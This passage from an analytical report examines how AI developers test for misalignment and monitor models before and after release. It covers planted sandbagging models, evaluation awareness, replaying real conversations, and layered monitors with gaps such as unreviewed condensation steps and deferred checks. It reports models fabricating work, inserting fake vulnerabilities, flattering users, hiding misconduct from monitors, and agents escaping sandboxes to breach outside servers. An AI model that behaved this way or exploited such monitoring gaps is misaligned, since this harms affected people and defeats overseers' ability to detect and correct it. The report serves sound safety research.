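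Pan still agrees with Anthropic's conclusion, largely because of priors. This is consistent, since someone who starts at 1% ends below 1% however reliable the assessment is, as the first row of the table shows. But a conclusion that depends on the prior has to be argued again for each new model. If a more capable model deserved a prior of 20%, most of that suspicion would remain after an assessment of unproven reliability.

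METR came to a similar position on an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement is about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it pointed to some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. It said it was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals. METR also said it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that developers don't have when they decide whether to release a model.

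### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

A planted failure may be easier to find than a natural one, because researchers usually create it with a short burst of narrow training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models made this way and found that the training left readable traces in their internal activity. A tool that detects those traces may score well in an experiment but miss a failure that developed gradually over a long training run. The UK contest guarded against this by giving honest models extra training too. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that findings about tools for reading a model's internals depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the planted model. It proposes checking whether the planted model's internal activity and written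 reasoning look natural before using that model as a test.

But a planted failure can also be harder to find than a natural one, because researchers often choose it to defeat the auditors, while a natural failure may not be adapted to any particular test. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models had learned to underperform directly, so they didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that chose to sandbag without being trained to might reveal the plan in its written reasoning, but it might also resist attempts to bring out its full ability, which the planted models didn't do.

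In an experiment closer to natural conditions, Anthropic used realistic variants of its production training to make four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 subtly misaligned. Its automated audit rated all four less aligned than comparison models. A brief manual review found highly concerning deception in each misaligned version, but it also found concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in all four comparison models. This is probably the best evidence that an audit can catch misalignment of the kind ordinary training might produce, though Sonnet 4 was much less capable than Mythos Preview.

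Natural failures are also less clearly defined than planted ones. In an experiment, somebody can check a guess against a description of the planted behaviour. After a real security incident, Anthropic investigated the biased reasoning of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, and could not identify a single root cause. Testers might notice a few symptoms of such a failure and reasonably disagree about whether they had found it.

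The auditors in these experiments also know there may be something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues told their agent to identify the planted behaviour and kept prompting it until it used up its budget. In the saboteur experiment, three of the five models were saboteurs. Before an ordinary release, staff expect the model to be sound and may accept an innocent explanation for a strange conversation, so they are likely to catch a smaller share of failures than auditors do in the experiments. They should also raise fewer false alarms than the auditors in the UK contest, who suspected every honest model in the first phase.

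### How many planted models would be enough

Even if planted failures were representative of real ones, there have been too few to estimate reliability precisely. Finding all three saboteurs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a reliability as low as 37%. At that level, a clean assessment would reduce a 5% probability of misalignment only to about 3.2%. Anthropic's one miss in one attempt is compatible, at the same confidence, with a reliability of up to 95%. It establishes that the audit can fail on that kind of model but gives little information about how often.

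A developer that wanted to show with 95% confidence that its audits catch at least 90% of hidden failures would need to plant failures in 29 models and find every one, by the same calculation as for a clean test run. Pooling the existing experiments doesn't meet this requirement, because the auditors had different tools, time and access, and some failures were much harder to find than others.

Repeating an assessment may also help less than it appears to. Suppose half of the possible misaligned models are an easy type that an assessment catches 90% of the time, and half are a hard type that it catches 10% of the time. The assessment catches 50% of misaligned models on average, so one clean result lowers a 5% probability that a model is misaligned to 2.6%. Five clean results lower it only to about 1.5%, because nearly all the misaligned models still undetected are the hard type. If each assessment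 had an independent 50% chance of catching any misaligned model, five clean results would lower the probability to about 0.16%. The 29 planted models would therefore have to include hard types in realistic proportions, and no developer knows what those proportions are.

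## Comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use

Nobody knows how closely planted failures resemble natural ones, but a developer can check whether a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. It has to measure how often the same behaviour occurs in both settings, using the same grader. Any gap between the two rates shows how far off a release threshold based on the test would have been, at least for failures the grader recognises.

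One possible cause of a gap is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and perhaps changes its behaviour.

### How often models recognise a test

Researchers can ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. They can also read its chain of thought for remarks about testing. Or they can look in its internal activity for signs that it recognises a test, which may be there even when the model writes nothing about it.

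The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early study that asked nine models whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. All the models labelled too many transcripts as tests.

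Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's test awareness on a much larger scale. They asked the model, checked its reasoning for mentions of a safety test, and counted instances of "metagaming", which is reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the task's story, such as how a grader will score the answer. OpenAI found that metagaming increased while it trained o3 and later models to be more capable.

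| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.02% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations replayed with the model | 5.1% | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | Almost 100% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for exploiting flaws in scoring | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

When asked, GPT-5.2 identified nearly every test, usually from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. But a model that can identify a test when asked may not have noticed it while working. Its written reasoning probably understates how often it noticed, because a model can notice without saying so. The 26.8% figure comes mostly from one test about sabotaging safety evaluations, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts. In the other tests for scheming, the rate ranged from zero to 14%.

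Models sometimes mistake real use for a test, too. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Those mistakes are harmless, but an agent's can be much more serious. Pan's *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* discusses two incidents in which Claude agents attacked real targets on the internet during cybersecurity tests. The agents sometimes appeared to think that parts of their surroundings, including the people they were attacking, were simulated.

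UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested four Claude models in 297 scenarios where they worked as research agents inside an AI company. It found no unprompted sabotage. But all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from deployment data when asked, so UK AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test.

Pan reviewed the institute's other results in separate notes on Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports the company publishes with its models. When the institute reproduced real deployment tasks in its test software, the models distinguished the copies from real data with 66% to 78% accuracy. Opus 4.6 scored 76% but never mentioned in the sabotage scenarios that it might be in a test, while Opus 4.7 scored 68% and mentioned it 21.3% of the time. How often a model mentions being tested is evidently a poor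 guide to how well it can recognise a test.

UK AISI also started some models partway through a task in which the earlier steps already showed an intent to sabotage the work. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. The institute considers this less direct evidence because a model may never face such a situation in practice. But one model could take over another's unfinished work, and the zero result in the unprompted scenarios does not show how it would behave in that case.

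### What happens when awareness is reduced

Anthropic has tried to measure how much awareness affects its results by suppressing it. Researchers compare a model's internal activity on contrasting prompts, such as descriptions of a test and of an ordinary conversation. They then weaken the pattern that distinguishes the two while the model goes through the company's automated behavioural audit. Pan gives these rates of misaligned behaviour:

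| Model | Ordinary audit | Audit with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Opus 4.6 would have met a 10% limit on misbehaviour in the ordinary audit but exceeded it with awareness suppressed. Comparisons between models can also change. In the ordinary audit, Opus 4.6 misbehaved a third less often than Opus 4.5, whose rate was about 12%. Under the intervention that raised each model's rate most, the rates were 17.5% for Opus 4.6 and 18% for Opus 4.5. Pan reasonably argues that Anthropic should publish the comparison with awareness suppressed as well as the ordinary one.

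For Opus 4.7, unprompted deception increased the most. The model fabricated data, claimed to be human and, in one case, inserted a fake vulnerability into code after failing to find a real one. The rate of deception stayed below 2%, and Anthropic called the results moderately concerning.

The rate measured with suppression may not be the true rate either, because suppression may not remove all of the model's awareness that it is being tested. In one highly unrealistic test of Opus 4.6, a tool that puts a model's internal activity into words found signs of this awareness in 98% of cases before suppression and 62% afterwards. Suppression also changes the model's internal activity, which may affect its behaviour for reasons unrelated to testing.

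In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural audit, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview had privately considered whether it was being tested. In 465 transcripts of real internal coding work, it found such signs in only seven of about 2,700 replies, and no reply mentioned a test. The signs were therefore far more common in the audit than in the routine work to which Anthropic wants to apply the results.

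Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company treats the problem as unresolved. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect, and may understand how they are monitored better than researchers believe. The company is building more realistic scenarios from internal transcripts, but it plans to keep using other evidence that doesn't depend on a test seeming real, such as live monitoring.

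### When models behave worse in tests

Anthropic's suppression experiments suggest that models behave somewhat better when they recognise a test. OpenAI found the opposite for one behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in similar real situations. The real cases came from de-identified records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

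Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones.

The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was measuring than on whether they recognised that it was a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly concluded that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. A model that thinks it is being tested on prompt injection presumably treats the warning as a trick to ignore.

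Those two figures could differ only because the easier cases also had a more obvious purpose. To test this, Hsu and Arnesen changed what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions, which is good evidence that the agent's belief about the objective itself affects its behaviour.

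For a release threshold, overstating failures is safer than understating them, but it can still mislead. Two models that respect warnings equally often in real use could differ by up to 27 points in the test, if one had the smallest gap and the other the largest. A developer could also raise a model's score by making the purpose of the test clearer, without benefiting users. OpenAI found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the test still has some value for comparing them. It is hard to say how much value, because the comparison covered only six models and the test cases only approximately matched real ones.

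Anthropic also found worse behaviour under grading in an August 2026 experiment. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to escape onto the internet or help with a terrorist plot. Anthropic could get it to do both by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

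No standard correction can cover both kinds of result. To adjust a test score for evaluation awareness, a developer has to measure how much the behaviour in question differs between tests and real use, and probably has to do so again for each new model. OpenAI has started to track this difference.

### Replaying real conversations before release

A test made from real conversations gives a model fewer cues to recognise. This is the idea behind OpenAI's replay method, which it calls deployment simulation:

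1. The developer samples users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, removes identifying information and keeps each conversation up to that point.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and fixed graders count the known kinds.
4. After release, the developer grades real replies in the same way and compares the rates.

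Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and left out enterprise accounts, employees and conversations with attached files. The rates they found in real use cover only these kinds of conversations, which may differ from the rest of ChatGPT's use.

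Researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. They improved the method and revised the forecasts after the model's release, but before they looked at the real rates. The table gives some of the results, in cases per million replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 250 | 159 | 159 |
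| Lying about tools | 650 | 1,982 | 2,068 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 887 | 921 | 1,102 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 126 | 106 | 321 |
| Supporting extremism | 9 | 13 | 46 |
| Fabricating facts | 2,677 | 1,272 | 3,223 |

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5 series. However, five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. These were the forecasts for the last three behaviours in the table, as well as for calculator hacking and false claims of real-world experience. If OpenAI had multiplied every forecast by four before comparing it with a limit, the result would have been at least as high as the real rate for every behaviour except calculator hacking. But with that margin, OpenAI would also reject many models that meet the limit.

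Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, and the planned statistical test found no advantage. It was more useful when behaviour changed: the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 behaviours, and the simulation was more accurate for eight of these. Developers most need a warning in such cases, because the old model's rates are a poor guide to the new model's.

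Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using GPT-5.4 to find out where the errors came from. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come mainly from the simulation. They concluded that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Much of the error is therefore an engineering problem in the simulation, which OpenAI can probably improve.

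They also found that the real rate of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week during a single model's deployment than it did between models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. A model that meets a limit in its first two weeks could exceed it a month later. Using the most recent conversations may make the forecasts more accurate.

The method's floor is one failure in 200,000 messages, or 5 per million. Ruling out new kinds of misbehaviour takes more data because the audit may need several examples to recognise one. Williams and colleagues assumed that ten would be enough. They allowed for up to ten new types and wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each type. To have no more than a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times in 700,000 replies, a type must occur about 29 times per million, which is an average of about 20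 times in that sample. The required rate would be about 8 per million if the audit could recognise a type from a single example, and higher than 29 per million if it needed more than ten.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because an agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read or change files and online services. Rebuilding all of those files and services as they were at the time is often impractical. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the harm the developer wants to predict.

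OpenAI instead has a second language model simulate the tools' responses. This simulator can consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of online services. In experiments that drew on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, OpenAI had another model try to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. That model wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when it had all of them.

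A more capable model may notice things that this judge, based on GPT-5.4, did not. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still show a model that its environment is artificial and affect its behaviour.

There is also less evidence that the forecasts are accurate for agents. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's coding sessions with the same model, the misbehaviour rates were similar to the real ones. That shows the simulated tools were fairly realistic, but forecasting a new model's behaviour is harder. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories, but Williams and colleagues did not compare that forecast with how the model later behaved in real use.

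Outside auditors can try a weaker version of the method without access to private data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. That is surprisingly accurate for such old conversations, but WildChat covers ordinary chat, so it can't be used for a comparable check on agents.

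### Live monitoring as a measuring instrument

A replay can contain only situations that arose with an earlier model, so a developer has to monitor a model's live activity to learn how it behaves when people use it in new ways. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a layered monitoring system that the company uses mainly to stop incidents. The system's records also measure how often models misbehave in real use.

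According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI screens traffic in stages. The first stage uses activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to flag as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms. A language model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a further stage compares the conversation with network logs and other outside records before the system alerts a person.

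OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag. This works like the audits of unflagged outputs described earlier, and each missed failure in the sample represents about 20 in all the unflagged traffic. Diario TI reports that OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. The sample shows only how often the probes miss something that the language model would recognise.

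To test the whole system, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour of agents from a July 2026 incident. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, the agents escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the replay, the strengthened monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach.

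This is encouraging, but it is one incident, and OpenAI had strengthened the monitors after it happened. Diario TI adds that nobody has published an independent check of the replay.

The monitors have also caught a new escape as it happened. During a training run in September 2026, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This shows that the system can work quickly on live activity, but measuring its sensitivity would require knowing how many other escapes it missed.

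OpenAI also tests the monitors on other recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but it did not publish the detection rates. It reported that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more than monitors built on two of its other models, partly because it had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol. A developer that changes monitors would have to run both the old and new ones on some of the same traffic to compare detected rates from before and after the change.

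*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unfamiliar misbehaviour from the way users respond to it. A user who objects to a false claim or an unwanted change can reveal a kind of failure that no grader was looking for. But users don't react to failures they don't notice, so this method misses them.

### Traffic that the monitors don't review

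A monitor can catch only what it reviews. The Hugging Face incident began in evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour, so their sensitivity to it was zero, however well they would have recognised it if running. The replay tested how well the monitors recognised the incident when they were running, so it could not have revealed that they had been off.

METR and Redwood Research found smaller gaps when they tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks in July and August 2026. Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic the system was supposed to cover may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The monitor did not check the points at which an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. It also ran only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could postpone the review indefinitely. Two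 settings controlled by the user's software could switch off monitoring of new agents.

The two organisations tested the version in place before OpenAI expanded the system, and they describe the exercise as a pilot. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one.

If failures are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed traffic, the share of failures that a monitor catches is its coverage multiplied by its sensitivity within the traffic it reviews. A monitor that reviews 90% of the traffic and recognises 80% of the failures there would catch 72% overall. But a monitor that waits for the agent to stop is more likely to miss long, uninterrupted sessions, which also give the agent more opportunities to do harm. A developer that multiplies the two percentages may therefore overestimate the share of failures its monitor catches.

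Coverage also differs between internal and external use. For customers' use of its most capable models, OpenAI runs an adapted version of the monitor that does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI's reviewers. This version covers only some ways of connecting to the models, and OpenAI's promises not to retain certain customers' data can limit the context available to the monitor. A low detected rate among customers may partly reflect these limits.

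Models can also affect a monitor's sensitivity. In earlier research, OpenAI found that a model penalised in training for reasoning that reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct and continue it. The company therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample. It also says that its advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. OpenAI has since disclosed that agents can also weaken monitoring during ordinary tasks.

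### Harm that safeguards prevent

Live records come from real users and real systems, so a developer can directly measure the rate of failures that the monitors recognise, instead of predicting it from tests. For common failures, such as lying about tools, these records are the best evidence available. OpenAI's internal records apply less well to other settings because they reflect how its own researchers work.

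Records from real use are much weaker evidence about what a model would do with fewer restrictions than about what it does under the current ones. OpenAI notes that safeguards that block an action also limit what the company can learn about how a model would act without them. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action 100 times per million tasks, and a filter stops 95 of those. The record of completed actions shows 5 per million, well under a limit of 50 per million. If the developer then removes the filter because the record looks good, the rate could rise to 100 per million.

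Counting the blocked attempts as failures would correct the problem in this example, if the filter records them all. But the agent may attempt the action less often when it knows about the filter. It may also lack the access it needs to attempt the action, so there are no attempts to count. For example, an agent that has worked for a month without access to a company's payment system has produced no evidence about how often it would misuse that access.

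## Release decisions and what came to light afterwards

A developer learns how good a release decision was only after making it, and only if somebody notices the failures that were missed beforehand. OpenAI and Anthropic have published fairly frank accounts of a few of their release decisions, covering what they measured before release and what they learned later. Each account can show how a failure got through, but not how often that happens.

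### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before launch. The model's results on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, including those on behaviour. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed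 their impression against the favourable test results and decided to launch.

By Sunday 27 April, after monitoring early use for two days, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The fixed tests had little or no sensitivity to sycophancy, and the A/B test may have made a sycophantic model look better. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and believes this probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test relied partly on the same ratings, so a more flattering model would tend to get a better result, and a launch rule based on user approval would have favoured releasing it.

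OpenAI had also tested each of the update's several changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is a proxy measure or testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle how strong a tester's doubt has to be. Hindsight may also make the doubts about GPT-4o look more informative than they were. If testers have similar reservations about half of all updates, and most of those updates turn out well, a slight feeling that something is off is weak evidence, but if such reservations are rare, ignoring them was a bad mistake. OpenAI could measure how reliable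 testers' doubts are by recording their predictions before each launch and checking them afterwards.

This failure was also easy to notice and reverse. Sycophancy shows up in ordinary conversation, a very large number of people could see it, and OpenAI still had the old model. A failure that users couldn't see, or that they liked, might have lasted for months.

### One day of testing for Claude Mythos Preview

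Anthropic used to let its staff work with a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview, in February 2026, the company added a 24-hour period of alignment testing before staff could use the model. It worried that a model this capable, if misaligned, could act against the company from inside its own systems.

According to Anthropic's system card for the model, only a small group could use it during those 24 hours, and nobody could run it in the company's internal agent tools. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They ran the automated behavioural audit twice, once with the model's evaluation awareness suppressed. They also replayed a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents, looked for sandbagging and tried to get the model to steal its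 own weights or Anthropic's cryptographic keys.

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. But it also found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor flagging them, and that the model sometimes claimed to have done work it hadn't done. After research leaders reviewed the recommendation, Anthropic opened the model to internal use by agents.

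Anthropic later reported that the test period had missed the most concerning behaviours it eventually saw in the model. They emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. The table gives some findings from automated monitoring of internal use, mostly about earlier versions of the model. A completion is a single model output.

| Behaviour | Rate per million completions |
|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction in order to finish a task | Under 100 |
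| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user probably wanted | Under 100 |
| Clear dishonesty, such as inserting a vulnerability into code and reporting it as a discovery | Under 2 |
| Putting confidential material on web pages that outsiders could open | Under 2 |

At these rates, a day of testing could easily have missed all four. For a behaviour that occurs 100 times per million completions, a test would need about 30,000 completions typical of real use to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. For a behaviour that occurs twice per million, it would need about 1.5 million. Since the published rates are upper limits, the number of completions needed would actually be higher. An audit that deliberately provokes misbehaviour can find it with fewer completions, but only if it recreates the situations in which the behaviour occurs.

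Anthropic thinks the test did not push the model hard enough on long tasks, which were its main concern. The automated auditor cannot easily simulate very long sessions, and rare behaviours take many sessions to find. The short deadline also encouraged the team to concentrate on blatant failures. Another cause, which will be harder to remove, is that only a few people could use the model. This restriction made the test safer, but it also meant that the model was given far fewer kinds of work than it would be in general use.

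The monitoring that followed caught the behaviours it recognised, but only during the internal use that the test was supposed to make safe, so Anthropic's own systems were exposed to them in the meantime. The company says that the attempts to get around restrictions were never subtle and often failed. That is reassuring about those attempts, but monitoring is most likely to miss subtle ones.

Anthropic still considers the test worthwhile and plans to repeat it for later models, with trial runs beforehand and more tests inside the software its agents use. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the miss, since outsiders would not otherwise know about it.

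### Models that a developer held back

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of a model that failed a release review. OpenAI shelved it in September 2026 because it had problems staying within its authorised scope and describing its work. OpenAI did not publish a figure for the threshold the model missed.

The decision shows that OpenAI's review can stop a launch, even of a flagship model at a time of strong competition. Some people doubt that any commercial developer's review can do this. The decision provides no evidence about the failures that the review misses, because a review that recognised only open overreach would also have stopped this model, and would have passed one that hid its overreach. Estimating how many unacceptable models get through requires evidence about models that were released, which a stopped model can't provide.

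Shelving a model also removes the best way to check the tests. GPT-6.1 Astra will have no public traffic to compare with its test results, so OpenAI can't learn that way whether the tests overstated the problem, as OpenAI's test of respect for warnings did for six other models. A developer that checks its tests only against models that passed will know much less about how well the tests work on models near or beyond the limit.

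In an earlier case, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after staff saw new kinds of failure, then later resumed it. To decide whether its new monitoring was good enough, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal sessions in which the model had pursued misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. In one of them, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and, without a good reason, began connecting to other live machines in its owner's area of the system. It also tried and failed to connect to other employees' machines. Whether that counts as low severity is debatable. The replay was a reasonable test of whether the new monitors would catch the old failures, but it could not show how they would handle new kinds.

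OpenAI has also stopped work for reasons that don't depend on a failure rate. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI required its strictest security measures for all work involving Astra models, and a significant number of training runs and tests stayed paused until staff moved them to environments that met the standard. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Engineers can check an environment for missing security measures without waiting for a model to misbehave in it, even when the detected failure rate is low. The required measures may still turn out to be inadequate.

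### Why the public record is selective

These cases are too few and too unusual to estimate how often release decisions are wrong. The developers wrote most of the accounts and chose which decisions to explain. The public hears about a bad release only if somebody recognises the failure and discloses it.

Suppose a developer releases 40 models and updates, and five contain a serious failure that its tests missed. Two of the failures are conspicuous, and users find them within a week. Nobody ever recognises the other three. The public record would show two bad decisions in 40, or 5%, when the real figure is 12.5%. Missed failures would also appear to come to light within days, because the record omits those that stay hidden. The GPT-4o case fits this pattern, so it isn't evidence that a rollback will usually come in time.

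Even the failures that a developer knows about may not become public. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. This is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the incidents may vary greatly in seriousness. But if the number is roughly right, OpenAI has described only a small share of them in detail.

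Selective reporting can also make developers look worse than they are, because a failed launch gets a detailed post-mortem while dozens of uneventful updates get only a line in the release notes. Nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger without a list of every decision and its outcome.

### What developers say they require

None of the decisions above depended on a published limit for harmful outputs. Developers' published general rules also rely mostly on judgement. OpenAI has its *Preparedness Framework*, reviews before each wider stage of use and proposals for training from September 2026. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose third version took effect in February 2026. Google's main document is its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which identifies capability levels that could pose severe risks and ways to detect and mitigate them.

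| Rule | What the developer has to establish | Form of the published standard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | It has sufficiently reduced the risks of a highly capable model | Judgement |
| OpenAI, reviews before internal use and public release | The model is safe enough for the next stage | Judgement |
| OpenAI, September 2026 proposals for training | Live monitors have high recall, and the model does not recognise tests too often | A sensitivity requirement in words, plus limits on test recognition |
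| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | A Risk Report assesses the danger from its models | Judgement, expressed in phrases such as "very low" |
| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* | It has identified dangerous capabilities and put mitigations in place | Capability levels, plus judgement |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Top management can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the evidence used in the company's risk assessments, including model tests, outside research, expert advice, experience with other released models, monitoring after release and, where relevant, investigations of serious incidents. This range of evidence is a better basis for a decision than any single rate, but it makes the decision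 harder to check. Honest people could disagree about the same evidence, and an outsider can't tell whether the standard dropped between models.

OpenAI's September proposals deal most directly with missed failures. They are part of its plans for safety cases, which are structured written arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The limit on how often models recognise tests addresses one way a test can become less able to detect failures without anyone noticing.

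Whether a model meets such a limit depends heavily on how the developer measures recognition. On the coding test SWE-Bench, GPT-5.2 would have failed a 10% limit if OpenAI had used the model's answers when asked, but passed if OpenAI had used mentions of a safety test in its written reasoning. A model that had learned to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning would also meet a limit based on that reasoning more easily.

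Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all the company's public models, and internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks. They grew out of an earlier report on sabotage. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about that report, describes six months of analysis that drew on hundreds of people and produced 60 pages on nine possible routes to catastrophe. The speaker says that working with real deployments revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. An analysis on this scale can go much further than a day of testing, but developers now release models too quickly to start from scratch each time. Much of the argument for a new model therefore has to come from the previous report, which requires assuming that the new model resembles the old one.

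Risk ratings expressed in words can be unclear. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. The original wording was presumably a drafting error, but readers cannot tell how much the risk differs between the two ratings, or what evidence would have justified "low".

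Developers could publish a maximum rate for common failures, such as fabricated facts, along with the sensitivity of the grader used to measure it, and they have little excuse not to. A number may not be better for a risk such as deliberate sabotage, because any figure would rest mostly on assumptions, and a precise percentage could make the estimate look better supported than it is.

### The dispute over Gemini 4

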